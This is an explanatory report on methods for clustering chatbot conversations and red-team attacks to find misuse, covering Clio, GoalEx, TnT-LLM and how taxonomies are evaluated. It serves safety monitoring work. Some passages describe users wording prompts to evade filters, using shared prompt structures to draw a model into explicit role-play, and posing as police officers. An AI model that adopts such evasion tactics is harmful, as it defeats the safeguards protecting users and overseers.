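On topics, Propose-Assign-Select groups texts about as well as the embedding methods, ahead on three collections and well behind Instructor on DBpedia. Its advantage there is that it also describes the groups. When the goal is location or language, the embedding methods fall far behind. E5 scored 96 on the topics of SynGoalEx but 27 on the languages of the same texts, which is no better than chance. Instructor scored 25 on languages even though its instruction asked for them. LDA did better on languages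 than on topics, presumably because texts in different languages share few words.

Embeddings therefore tend to group texts by topic, whatever the analyst wants. If a red team wanted its attacks grouped by tactic, k-means would probably return forgery and stalking again unless the summaries stated only the tactic. Propose-Assign-Select forms its groups without embeddings.

Style was hard for Propose-Assign-Select too. With the default models, GPT-3.5-Turbo as proposer and the small open model Flan-T5-XL as assigner, the score was 31. The proposer returned some "styles" that were really subjects, such as health and wellness advice. With GPT-4 as proposer and GPT-3.5-Turbo as assigner, the score rose to 45, and the descriptions were closer to the actual styles. The proposer described rap as "using rhymes and rhythm", but poems as texts that incorporate foreign languages. These are 2023 models,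 and newer ones would probably do better, but the result shows that a language model can also revert to topics when the goal is to group by style.

Newer embeddings have not removed the bias toward topic over style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 text representations on tasks where style matters more than subject. It scored clustering by V-measure, which runs from 0 to 100 in its tables and is high when each cluster contains one class and each class stays in one cluster. The model that Clio used in 2024, all-mpnet-base-v2, scored 8.5, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which ranks near the top of the standard benchmark for general-purpose embeddings, scored 2.7. A team that replaced the old model with the new one might get better clusters by topic and even worse clusters by style.

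Models trained on style did better, but the best reached only 25.9. Most of *STEB*'s datasets concern the styles of individual authors, which differ from attack tactics. A tactic such as claiming to be a police officer is partly content, so general-purpose embeddings may pick up some of it. Style embeddings would be more directly useful for linking attacks by the same person. In a small test of finding texts by a given author, one style embedding model ranked a correct text first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

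### Trees of descriptions

To build a tree, Wang and colleagues run the algorithm on the whole collection and then again inside every cluster with more than 20 texts. For these later runs, they add the parent cluster's description to the goal and request finer categories. For a cluster described as "asks for help with forging a document", the second run might produce identity papers, medical papers and academic certificates.

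They tried this on 12 practical problems, including customer complaints, errors in model-written summaries and debate arguments, with 400 texts for each. They set K to 8, used GPT-4 as proposer and Claude v1.3 as assigner, and let each text belong to more than one cluster. The proposer also wrote longer descriptions, each with a clarification and an example.

People evaluated only the top level of each tree. In the test described earlier, they matched texts to the right description 80% of the time. Two of the paper's authors also compared pairs of descriptions for relevance to the goal, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged the Propose-Assign-Select description more relevant than Instructor's in 30% of pairs and less relevant in 12%. Against LDA, the figures were 51% and 13%. The remaining pairs were ties, so in most comparisons with Instructor the judges saw no difference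 in relevance from stating the goal.

Coverage was poor, with an average of 66% of the texts fitting at least one cluster and 60% fitting exactly one. If 66% of the clustered texts also fitted a cluster at the next level, only 44% of all texts would have a second-level category. Wang and colleagues argue that it may be better to leave a text out than to force it into an unsuitable cluster. A safety team would probably agree, as long as somebody reads the 34% left out. Those texts belong to no branch, so the deeper runs never process them.

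The trees were also uneven. In one built from arguments against spanking children, the category "discusses the cycle of violence" appeared on both the first and second levels. Another category, "employs rhetorical questions", describes how people argue, although the goal was to find types of argument. Wang and colleagues concede that the algorithm cannot yet build coherent taxonomies. Each run has information only about its own branch, so it can't detect a duplicate elsewhere. The algorithm also has no step like Clio's for merging proposed headings.

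### Costs for someone looking for hazards

The assigner judges every text against every candidate. For 100,000 texts and 30 candidates, that is 3 million judgments, plus more for any candidates added in later rounds. If each judgment uses a 100-token summary and 50 tokens of instructions, the total is 450 million input tokens. At $0.25 per million, the price in Tamkin and colleagues' estimate for Clio, this costs about $113, more than Clio's whole run. Judging full conversations of 1,000 tokens would cost about $790. Neither sum is large for an AI developer, but both grow with the number of texts multiplied by the number of candidates, so a million conversations and 200 candidates would cost about 67 times as much.

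An assigner that answers "No" when uncertain will also miss texts. When Wang and colleagues gave Flan-T5-XL the correct descriptions for DBpedia, it almost never put a text in the wrong category, but on average it found only 61% of the texts that belonged in each one, and just 26% of those about artists. A stronger model would presumably find more. For hazards, a team might instead tell the assigner to answer "Yes" when uncertain and accept some irrelevant texts, since a person can discard those quickly.

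Small categories are at a disadvantage in the selection step, because a description that fits only three texts lowers the loss by at most 3. Suppose one place is left on the list. "Asks how to poison a water supply" fits three attacks that no other description covers, so adding it lowers the loss by 3. "Asks for help with a prank" fits 40 uncovered attacks and 60 covered ones, so adding it lowers the loss by 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 10, and it is selected instead. In the version that adds 10 to the loss for each cluster, a category of three texts could enter the list only as part of a set chosen by an approximate solver.

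The proposer may not have written the poisoning description, and even if it did, the selection step may have dropped it. When Wang and colleagues matched each DBpedia category with its best candidate, the candidates found 80% of the category's texts on average, but only 62% after selection. On the New York Times topics, the average fell from 86% to 69%. The optimizer is right to reject some broad candidates, which this measure doesn't penalize, but Wang and colleagues regard the drop as room for improvement. They also list the discovery of minority clusters as future work. Their test with unequal categories cut the smallest ones to a quarter of their original size, so it reveals little about a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 texts.

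A larger K would help because narrow categories could fill the extra places, but the loss would still count three poisoning attacks the same as three complaints about the weather. A team could multiply each text's penalty by a severity score. With a weight of 20, a category covering the three poisoning attacks would lower the loss by 60 and easily displace the pranks. The published algorithm has no such weights, but adding them would keep the problem linear, so the same software could solve it.

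Building a tree also helps if the three attacks fit a top-level category. In a cluster of 40 attacks on strangers, they make up 7.5% of the total and may well get their own description. If they fit no top-level category, they stay among the leftovers.

Despite these drawbacks, the analyst can state a safety goal directly. A red team could run the algorithm once to group attacks by harm and again to group them by tactic, without writing new summaries or choosing another embedding model. The analyst has to specify the kind of difference that matters but doesn't need to know in advance which harms or tactics will turn up. The goal also limits what the analyst can find, since grouping attacks by harm won't reveal, for example, that half of them were written as poems.

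Texts may also belong to several clusters, as in TnT-LLM, so a request for a forged prescription can count under both forgery and drugs. The selection loss adds 0.5 for each such text. With the numbers used earlier for Clio's tree, 120 prescription requests would add 60 to the loss, while dropping the drug category would leave 300 other conversations uncovered, so both categories would stay. A further prompt lists the chosen descriptions and has a model assign each text to the best match, but only when a user or a benchmark requires a single cluster per text. In Wang and colleagues' example, a news report on a new American embassy in Germany is literally about real estate but belongs under international politics. The choice may be harder for a hazard, and there is seldom a good reason to force it.

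### Descriptions as parameters of a model

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea behind GoalEx by using true-or-false descriptions as the parameters of statistical models, so that a fitted model is readable. For clustering, the method starts with K points in the embedding space and moves them as k-means would. A language model then reads texts sorted by their closeness to each point and proposes descriptions of what the closest ones have in common. The method keeps the descriptions whose true-or-false answers best match the closeness. In each of ten rounds, it removes the least useful description and tries to find a better one.

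On five collections with known topics, this method reached an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.62 for GoalEx. K-means on embeddings reached 0.65 but doesn't describe its clusters. Simply prompting a language model for categories reached 0.27, which suggests that a list drafted from samples and never checked against the texts can be very poor.

Their loss is kinder to small categories. Each text costs the logarithm of the size of its cluster, and a text that fits no description goes into a background cluster containing all $N$ texts, at a cost of $\log N$. A category of $n$ texts that would otherwise be in the background therefore saves

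$$n \log \frac{N}{n}.$$

In a collection of 100,000 texts, a category of 10,000 saves about 23,000 and a category of three saves about 31. The ratio is roughly 740 to 1, compared with 3,333 to 1 under the GoalEx loss. With a small K, the three-text category would still be an obvious candidate for removal in each round. But a description that fits every text saves nothing, so "asks for something harmful" would no longer be selected.

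Zhong and colleagues also built a tree from WildChat, partly so that developers could find and ban unforeseen harmful uses. They took the opening messages of 2,048 conversations, formed six clusters, and split each cluster of more than 32 messages into four. Their method returned "requesting graphic design prompts" where LDA returned the words "ar prompt description detailed". But a sample of 2,048 has only about a 19% chance of containing a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and a description that fits a single message is unlikely to be selected. Zhong and colleagues also say that checking every text against every candidate is slow and that some of the descriptions are redundant.

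An analyst steers the method by stating the goal in one sentence of the prompt that asks for descriptions. When Zhong and colleagues asked it to group mathematics problems by the skills they require, it returned categories that corresponded to the collection's five labelled areas. However, the starting points still come from embeddings computed without the goal, and areas of mathematics are close to topics, so the test does not establish that the method could group attacks by tactic.

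The same framework can describe how two sets of texts differ. Zhong and colleagues gave it queries labelled by whether people preferred the answer from Llama-3-70B or from Claude 3 Opus. In the resulting descriptions, Llama did better on open-ended questions and worse on technical ones. A red team could label attacks by whether they succeeded and get readable descriptions of the successful ones.

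### Fewer calls and balanced samples

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterFusion*, also argue that clustering needs a stated goal, but they use fewer judgments. A model drafts exactly K topics with definitions, and then one call per text assigns a topic from the list. For 100,000 texts, this takes 100,000 calls instead of 3 million. The saving in tokens is smaller because each call includes the whole list. Each text also gets only one topic, so the forged prescription is again under forgery or drugs but not both. Asking the model to mark every topic that fits would allow both with few extra tokens, though one answer about 30 topics may be less careful than 30 separate answers.

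Before drafting the topic list, ClusterFusion embeds the texts, divides them into twice as many groups as the list will have topics, and draws the same number of texts from each group. With 60 groups and a sample of 1,200, every group supplies 20 texts, even if it contains only five and the algorithm has to repeat them. A rare hazard that forms its own group therefore makes up a much larger share of the texts the model sees, which TnT-LLM's random batches don't ensure. Because the grouping relies on embeddings, a rare tactic spread over many subjects doesn't benefit.

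Accuracy also depended on the order of the texts in the prompt. On 2,472 social media posts in 89 categories, accuracy (the share of texts in the right cluster after the best matching of clusters to categories) averaged 71.6% with texts in random order and 87.1% with similar texts next to each other, though the second figure had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over the five runs. When Xu and colleagues supplied the correct topics, GPT-4o sorted about 80% to 92% of texts correctly on the four collections that they can share. Writing the topic list was therefore the weak step, and it is likely to be for hazards that no existing list covers.

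The benefit of a stated purpose depends on the collection. When Xu and colleagues clustered 406 YouTube comments on an OpenAI product announcement, adding domain knowledge and the user's preferences to the prompts raised accuracy from 53.8% to 66.0%. With the domain knowledge, the model separated remarks about a competitor from general complaints. With the preferences, it put jokes about the presenter's beard and a salad bowl into one low-priority cluster, which left more of the K clusters for other subjects. A safety team could group harmless chatter the same way, but something harmful might end up in the low-priority cluster.

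Löwe and Silcock found a smaller effect when they removed the free-text purpose from agentic clustering. Mean ARI fell by 0.05, and the loss was greatest for collections with several valid groupings. Two of their benchmarks, MASSIVE-Intent and MASSIVE-Domain, contain the same requests, labelled once by intent and once by broader domain. If a method receives identical instructions for both, nothing in its input indicates which grouping to produce.

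Wang and colleagues hoped others would extend GoalEx to images, and related methods now exist. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) sorts images by a criterion the user states in one sentence and puts each image in exactly one cluster. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models that read both images and text to do the same. Its test sets contain only 10 to 30 images from two classes, so they don't test whether it can sort a large set of image-based attacks with an unknown number of tactics.

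## How the accuracy of a generated taxonomy is measured

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a forged prescription, and k-means clusters their conversations with 900 requests for sick notes and referral letters. A claim that the resulting taxonomy is accurate could mean any of four things.

- **Does the summary fit the conversation?** Yes, if it is something like "to write a prescription for a painkiller".
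- **Does the name fit the cluster?** Yes, if the model calls it "Write medical documents".
- **Does each member belong in its cluster?** Yes, because a prescription is a medical document.
- **Are these the right categories at all?** Not for someone looking for hazards, who needed a separate category for forged prescriptions.

Researchers have measured summaries, names and membership much more thoroughly than the choice of categories.

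### Clio's manual review

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage of Clio by hand. Raters compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries of them. Half were a random sample from Claude.ai's free and Pro users, and half had a last turn that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The raters accepted 96% of the summaries overall, 93% for the random conversations and 98% for the flagged ones. The errors, about nine in total, were mainly the omissions from long conversations mentioned earlier. With only 100 conversations in each half, the difference between seven errors and two could easily be chance.

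On the same 200 conversations, Claude's concern scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with people's. Spearman's coefficient compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical, so it can be high even if Claude consistently scores lower than people. This agreement in ranking is good enough for comparing clusters, but a team that screens for scores of 3 or more also needs Claude to give a 3 where its staff would. The flagged half probably spread the scores over the whole scale, so the correlation could be lower in ordinary traffic, where most conversations would score 1.

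The raters reviewed 5,904 assignments in 183 base clusters, 100 built from random conversations and 83 from flagged ones. The names were accurate for 99% of the random clusters and 96% of the flagged ones. The most common fault in the flagged clusters was a name that was too generic about the harm, as "Assist with illegal activity" would be for a cluster about forged prescriptions. About three of the flagged clusters had inaccurate names, which matters because a safety team uses the names to decide which clusters to open.

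On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock under "analyze business case studies". An error rate of 3% is low enough for describing what most people use Claude for, but it is almost no use for judging how accurately Clio places conversations about a rare hazard. If 100 in a million conversations concerned forged prescriptions, Clio could misplace all of them and the error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

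The raters also reviewed 1,094 assignments of clusters to higher-level headings and found that 97% of the headings had accurate titles. Tamkin and colleagues give no separate error rate for the assignments, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude put a cluster under the wrong heading. Broad titles such as "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" are also easy to rate as accurate.

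### Clio's test on synthetic conversations

The manual review examined one stage at a time, so Tamkin and colleagues also tested several stages together on conversations whose subjects they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories of ordinary requests, such as financial planning, and 18 of concerning requests, such as illegal drug manufacturing. A helpful-only version of Claude, which rarely refuses requests, divided these into narrower subjects. Claude then wrote prompts on each subject, in 15 languages and with varying length and tone, and continued them into conversations. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations and 19,488 concerning ones.

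Clio summarized the conversations and formed base clusters without access to the categories. The researchers then set the next level of the tree to the true categories, and Claude assigned each base cluster to the best match. For the ordinary data, 94% of conversations ended up in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy by language ranged from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English.

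Accuracy on the concerning data was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to model evasiveness, both in Clio's processing and in generating the synthetic conversations. Some of the concerning categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

The 94% measures how well Clio sorts conversations into a correct list of categories, not whether it would have produced that list, because the researchers supplied the true categories. With real traffic, nobody can supply a correct list. The test was also easy in other ways. The categories averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so none was rare. A base cluster that mixed two different ways of making drugs would still count as correct, since both belong under illegal drug manufacturing. The conversations were also probably tidier than real ones, because Claude wrote each to fit a single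 subject.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both datasets without supplying any categories, which tests whether it could find the categories on its own. They compared the results with the true categories in confusion matrices, tables that show how many conversations from each true category went into each of Clio's. They judged from these tables that Clio's categories were sensible, but they calculated no score. They could have calculated an ARI from the same tables.

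Some matches were close. Most software questions went into a category for software development, and the largest group of conversations about academic cheating went into "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". But a significant fraction of the geopolitics questions went into "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", which the paper calls valid but suboptimal. Geopolitics was one of only 20 subjects in the data, and a reader could not tell from that heading that it was included.

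### Judging without true labels

Real collections rarely come with true labels, and checking thousands of assignments by hand is slow, so researchers often use language models as judges. *CALLIOPE*, from Google, tests cluster membership with the odd-one-out task described earlier. To test cluster names, it gives the judge five conversations from one cluster and the descriptions of several clusters, and the judge has to pick the description that matches.

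A taxonomy can score well on one of these tests and poorly on the other. CALLIOPE and Urania did about equally well on the odd-one-out task under privacy constraints, but CALLIOPE did much better on the naming test. To protect users, Urania adds noise to the keyword counts it uses to name each cluster, which probably makes the names worse without affecting the groups. *CALLIOPE* warns that scores are meaningful only in relation to cluster size, because the odd one out is harder to spot in a varied cluster.

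Consistency between judges is another substitute for true labels. *Building Data-Driven Occupation Taxonomies* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) uses it to evaluate CLIMB, a cluster-first system that builds a tree of occupations from job advertisements. A language model judges whether pairs of advertisements are for the same occupation, and a small classifier learns from these judgments to score every other pair. CLIMB clusters the advertisements by these scores instead of by distances between embeddings. A safety team could train a similar classifier on whether two attacks seek the same harm. To build the tree, one model proposes broader categories and another sends them back if a cluster has no parent or more than one.

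Three language models then separately labelled advertisements that CLIMB had not used. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa and, in brackets, the share of advertisements that fitted some category. ESCO is an occupation classification that experts drew up for the European Commission.

| Advertisements from | CLIMB | TnT-LLM | ESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestine | 0.73 (99%) | 0.59 (89%) | 0.46 (95%) |
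| Botswana | 0.63 (98%) | 0.42 (81%) | 0.56 (99%) |
| United States | 0.54 (97%) | 0.62 (79%) | 0.46 (97%) |

CLIMB has the highest agreement for Palestine and Botswana. It scores lower for the United States largely because its taxonomy there is larger, with 671 occupations at the lowest level compared with 130 in total for TnT-LLM. Two levels up, where CLIMB has 190 categories, agreement was 0.67. Judges agree more easily on broad categories, so a high score may only mean that the categories are few and clear. For example, three models could agree perfectly that a request for a forged prescription belongs under "Write medical documents", even though that category doesn't mention the forgery.

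Repeating a run can also reveal weak categories. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) points out that a model asked to invent labels gives different ones when the dataset is shuffled, while k-means can produce stable clusters. An analyst could shuffle the texts, run the pipeline several times and trust a category more if it appears every time. But a stable list can still miss a hazard, for example if k-means puts the forged prescriptions with the sick notes in every run.

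### How often people agree with a model's labels

A model is useful as a judge only if people would mostly reach the same verdicts. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label the conversations of about 12,000 Bing Copilot users. For intents and subjects, they used prompts closely based on TnT-LLM's and relied on Wan and colleagues' earlier comparison of GPT-4 with a human consensus. That comparison gave a Cohen's kappa (the version of kappa for two raters) of 0.57 for intents and 0.70 for subjects.

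Two researchers checked by hand a model's labels for whether a chatbot had completed the user's task. Task completion isn't a topic category, but the check shows how an overall agreement rate can mislead. The researchers drew 300 conversations from WildChat, 100 for each label the model had assigned, and labelled them without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with each other on 62% of the conversations, while one agreed with the model on 52% and the other on 39%. Unfinished tasks were far more common in the sample than in ordinary traffic, so the researchers reweighted the results by how common each label is. They estimate that they would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of all WildChat conversations.

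The reweighting raises the figures because people mostly agreed with the model on the most common label. The shares below are calculated from the counts Hicke and Tomlinson publish.

| Label from the model | First person agreed | Second person agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 77% | 95% |
| Partially completed | 23% | 16% |
| Not completed | 59% | 13% |

Many of the disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as a user who typed only "Hi". The second person would agree with the model on an estimated 81% of conversations overall but agreed with only 13% of its "not completed" labels. A hazard label would be much rarer than "not completed", so overall agreement would be an even poorer measure of its accuracy. A team that wants to know whether its model recognizes a rare harm should draw a sample for each label, as Hicke and Tomlinson did, and report the results separately.

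### Comparing generated taxonomies with human ones

Whether the categories are right is easier to study when experts have already drawn up a taxonomy from the same texts. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, collected eight such taxonomies from seven software engineering papers, which each covered between 81 and 1,946 items, including bug reports and faulty code. The researchers ran TnT-LLM and CLIMB on the same items with each of five language models and compared the results with the experts' taxonomies in four ways.

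- **Quality:** Three language models rated each taxonomy from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria. These cover how clear the categories are, whether the levels run logically from general to specific, how little the categories overlap, and how completely they cover the field.
- **Alignment:** One score measures how much of the experts' list has a close match in the generated one, from 0 to 1. Others compare the shape and size of the trees.
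- **Reliability:** Three models sorted the items into each taxonomy. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, shows how consistently they did so.
- **Efficiency:** The researchers recorded the cost and running time.

The table shows the range of averages over the five models that generated the taxonomies.

| | TnT-LLM | CLIMB | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the experts' categories | 0.87–0.90 | 0.77–0.85 | – |
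| Agreement at the lowest level | 0.57–0.65 | 0.49–0.59 | 0.59 |
| Cost per taxonomy | $1.09–27.34 | $0.13–0.96 | – |

TnT-LLM's quality ratings differed from the experts' by an average of only 0.02 points. CLIMB's were about one point lower, mostly because its categories overlapped. Nakashima and colleagues also had two people rate some of the taxonomies, and chose as judges only models that agreed with these raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. This excluded Llama 4 Maverick, whose agreement with both raters was slightly below zero.

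CLIMB did nearly as well as TnT-LLM when an item's wording indicated its category, and worse when the category had to be inferred. One collection, for example, sorts software builds by why they fail unpredictably. For a build that timed out connecting to a server, the experts' category was "Timeout Issues" and TnT-LLM's was "Network Connectivity and Timeout Errors". CLIMB produced both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the judges were split between them. The category of a red-team attack often has to be inferred too, because a request for a scene in a novel and a request from a supposed police officer may seek the same information with few words in common.

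TnT-LLM had the opposite problem on a collection of discussions about quantum software. Its taxonomy had 307 categories across all levels, while the experts' had 92 and CLIMB's had 83 on average. The score for matching the experts' categories measures only recall, so the extra categories didn't lower TnT-LLM's score. In a set of attacks, some extra categories might be hazards that the experts had missed, but most would probably be near-duplicates that someone would have to read.

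The study is the best available evidence on whether these methods choose categories as experts do, but it doesn't test whether they find hazards. Nakashima and colleagues instructed both methods to match the experts' number of levels and categories, which nobody knows in advance for a new collection. The quality judges saw the taxonomy and its purpose but not the underlying items, so they could not notice when a group of items had no category. Ratings for coverage of the field had almost no correlation with how consistently models applied the taxonomy (−0.09), so measuring consistency cannot replace checking coverage. Nakashima and colleagues also acknowledge that categories that differ from the experts' may hold insights the experts overlooked, but a method would not score higher for finding them.

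### Why known labels are a poor guide to unknown hazards

The ARI and the reconstruction test only reward a method for finding categories that somebody has already labelled, and the ARI even penalizes it for finding others. For example, suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 requests in four equal categories, one of them health questions, and 20 of the 250 health questions are really attempts to get forged prescriptions that the labellers missed. A method that matched the labels except for putting those 20 requests in their own category would get a lower ARI than one that matched the labels exactly.

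One method returns exactly the four labelled categories and gets an ARI of 1. Another differs only in giving the 20 forged prescriptions a category of their own. It gets 0.975, because the benchmark puts forged prescriptions and ordinary health questions in the same category, so every pair of the two counts as wrongly separated. The difference is small, but the better method has the lower score, and someone choosing by score would pick the one that leaves the forged prescriptions among ordinary health questions. Löwe and Silcock's agents lost points in a similar way on CLINC150, when they made new categories from requests that the benchmark had left unlabelled.

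The same is true of agreement with human labels. If people label 1,000 conversations from a fixed list and a model agrees with them 95% of the time, both may have put the forged prescriptions under health. Their agreement shows only that they understand the list in the same way.

### Hiding a known category

A team can test discovery directly by hiding a kind of harm it knows about and checking whether the pipeline finds it. This would work for both cluster-first and category-first pipelines.

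1. The team picks a harm for which it has a few hundred real attacks, such as forged prescriptions, and removes every mention of it from the pipeline's prompts and stated goal.
2. It takes 100,000 ordinary conversations and searches them for the harm, so that it knows roughly how many examples are already there.
3. It mixes in the attacks in different amounts, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300, and runs the pipeline several times with each.
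4. In each tree, it finds the node, at any level, whose members best match the hidden attacks, and calculates its F1 score.
5. It shows the names in the tree to people who don't know which harm it hid and asks them to list the harms they notice.

Suppose the team hides 100 attacks and the best node contains 130 conversations, 80 of which are hidden attacks. Its precision is 0.62, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.70, so the pipeline has found the category. If the node is named "Explain prescription rules and pharmacy procedures", readers will probably miss it, and the team has to improve the naming, not the grouping. If the attacks are instead spread evenly over 20 clusters of 100, the best F1 is 0.05, and renaming the clusters would not help. The most useful result would be the smallest number of attacks that the pipeline finds reliably.

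The team also needs a control run without the hidden attacks. A language model that drafts a list of harms might include forgery simply because it often appears on such lists. *CALLIOPE* notes that when its privacy protection leaves no keywords to work from, the model proposes topics from its internal knowledge, and that these can still be meaningful. If the hidden category also appears in the control run, its presence in the main run doesn't show that the method found the attacks. For the same reason, anthrax would be a poor choice of harm unless the team changed Clio's summarizing prompt, which mentions it.

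Testing ten harms at four sizes, with three runs each, would take 120 runs. For Clio, the team could extract the summaries of the ordinary conversations once, for about $45, and reuse them in every run. Naming the clusters and building the tree would cost about $39 per run by the corrected estimate, so the whole test would cost about $4,700 at 2024 prices.

Tamkin and colleagues don't report such a test, but their synthetic data would be enough for a rough one. They could add 20 of the conversations about illegal drug manufacturing to the 19,476 ordinary ones and check whether the taxonomy has a node about making drugs. Real attacks by many testers would be better, because conversations that one model wrote on one subject tend to be similar and may cluster too easily.

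Somebody has already thought of even a hidden harm, and it probably appears in the models' training data. *CALLIOPE* describes topics that emerged after the embedding model was trained as a weak point of clustering with embeddings. A team could simulate a new hazard more closely by hiding one that appeared after every model in the pipeline was trained, such as a scam based on a recently launched product.

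## What these pipelines have found in misuse and red-team data

Anthropic has published several accounts of what its staff found when they ran Clio and related systems on real conversations. Most of the published findings are new instances of hazards the company already prohibited or errors in safety classifiers, rather than kinds of hazard that nobody had listed. Anthropic chose which cases to describe, so outsiders can't tell how often a suspicious cluster turned out to be harmless.

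### Three groups of accounts

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Clio led Anthropic to remove accounts from Claude.ai. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Publishers often make such requests, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the accounts also worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's normal filters. Clio grouped the conversations into one large cluster. Staff then investigated and concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, which the policy forbids.

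Comparing the wording of prompts might not have been enough to link the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the attempts used formats that simple string matching would have missed. For example, "List twenty keywords for a page on roof repair" shares little text with a half-empty table of search terms that a user asks Claude to complete for a roofing company. Summaries of the two requests would be almost the same, so k-means would probably group them.

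In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Someone reading just one of these conversations could have reported it as a violation, but would not have known about the other accounts. Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation of this rule, and Tamkin and colleagues explain that it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. The answer to Clio's question about the user's request would record the role-play but probably not the prompt structure, so staff may have recognized the shared structure only after opening the conversations.

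In the third case, several accounts had heavy traffic that suggested policy violations, and staff found that they were reselling access to Claude without authorization. Tamkin and colleagues don't explain how staff identified the reselling. The topics of the conversations seem unlikely to have revealed it, because a reseller's customers could ask about anything. But authorized staff can link the results of safety runs to individual accounts, and an account with conversations in hundreds of unrelated clusters would look odd.

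All three cases were new instances of hazards that Anthropic's policies already covered, namely spam networks, explicit content and resale. Clio connected conversations that looked unrelated, or drew attention to accounts that behaved strangely. This helps enforcement, but it is weaker evidence that Clio can find a hazard nobody had thought of. The groups were also large enough to stand out.

### What staff do with a suspicious cluster

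Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as leads that need checking. A few authorized members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team, which enforces the usage policy, open the underlying conversations in a secure environment and decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on how their conversations are clustered.

Automatic bans would remove innocent users in two ways. In the manual review described earlier, Clio put about 3% of conversations in the wrong cluster. At that rate, banning every account in a spam cluster of 1,000 conversations from 1,000 accounts would remove about 30 people whose conversations didn't belong there. Bans would also remove innocent users whose conversations were in the right cluster. For example, an honest roofer who asked for keywords would be correctly grouped with spammers, and only the rest of the account's activity could tell them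 apart.

The published cases come from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Anthropic also uses Clio for safety investigations of some traffic from its API, which lets other companies' software use Claude, but it doesn't publish those results.

### A product launch and an election

In October 2024, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop by moving the pointer, clicking and typing. Red teams had tested this feature, called computer use, but Anthropic didn't expect them to have anticipated every risk. Staff therefore used Claude to pick out conversations that involved the feature, and ran Clio on a large sample. Tamkin and colleagues write that the results helped the Trust and Safety team refine its safety measures, understand the harms better and act against accounts. They don't name any of the harms, so a reader can't judge whether any were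 new.

A second Anthropic system monitored the same feature, and the published account of it is more specific. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method that summarizes in two stages, without embeddings or clusters. A model first condenses each exchange, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user is doing. The report cites individual exchanges so that a person can check them.

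Summarizing an account's requests together helps when a single action is ambiguous. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A report on several hundred such requests from one account would make it much easier to tell which. Clio could put the clicks of many users in one cluster, but it doesn't write a history of each user.

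The model also gets a list of harms, arranged by severity and illustrated with examples, and an instruction to flag clearly harmful use even if the list doesn't cover it. Following that instruction, it flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which were not on the list. Of the published findings, this comes closest to an unlisted hazard, although it was missing only from that list. Safety teams have long worried about explosives, and the model could recognize the danger because its training data presumably discuss it at length. A harm that people have not yet written about would be harder to recognize.

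Anthropic's staff compared a varied sample of single-exchange summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was involved. When reviewers agreed that a report on a user suggested a violation, they read the exchanges it cited and a random selection of the user's other exchanges, which also let them check the report. Apart from the activity of known red-teamers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, another known hazard.

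In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations that the screener had linked to politics or voting. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the US political system. Staff examined others more closely, often by running Clio again and sometimes by reading a limited number of conversations. They removed accounts where they found violations. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy bans.

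Tamkin and colleagues had also worried about disinformation aimed at particular groups of voters and about the impersonation of candidates and election officials. They report no cases of either but warn that Clio cannot prove that something is absent. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), Anthropic also used Clio to monitor queries about elections around the world that year.

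For the launch and the election, the analysts had to name a situation in which harm was likely, but not the harm itself. This takes less foresight than listing hazards, but it works only for hazards connected with events that somebody considers worth monitoring.

### Comparing clusters with safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They drew 500,000 random conversations from Claude.ai between 31 October and 13 November 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each one a concern score. They then compared each cluster's mean score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The Pearson correlation was 0.71, so a linear fit would account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

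Clusters are worth examining when their concern scores don't match how often their conversations were flagged. A cluster with a high score and few flags may contain harmful conversations that the classifiers missed, while one with a low score and many flags may contain false alarms.

| Subject of the conversations | Probable error | What Tamkin and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés and job applications | False alarm | Often flagged, perhaps because personal details resemble the tracking of people |
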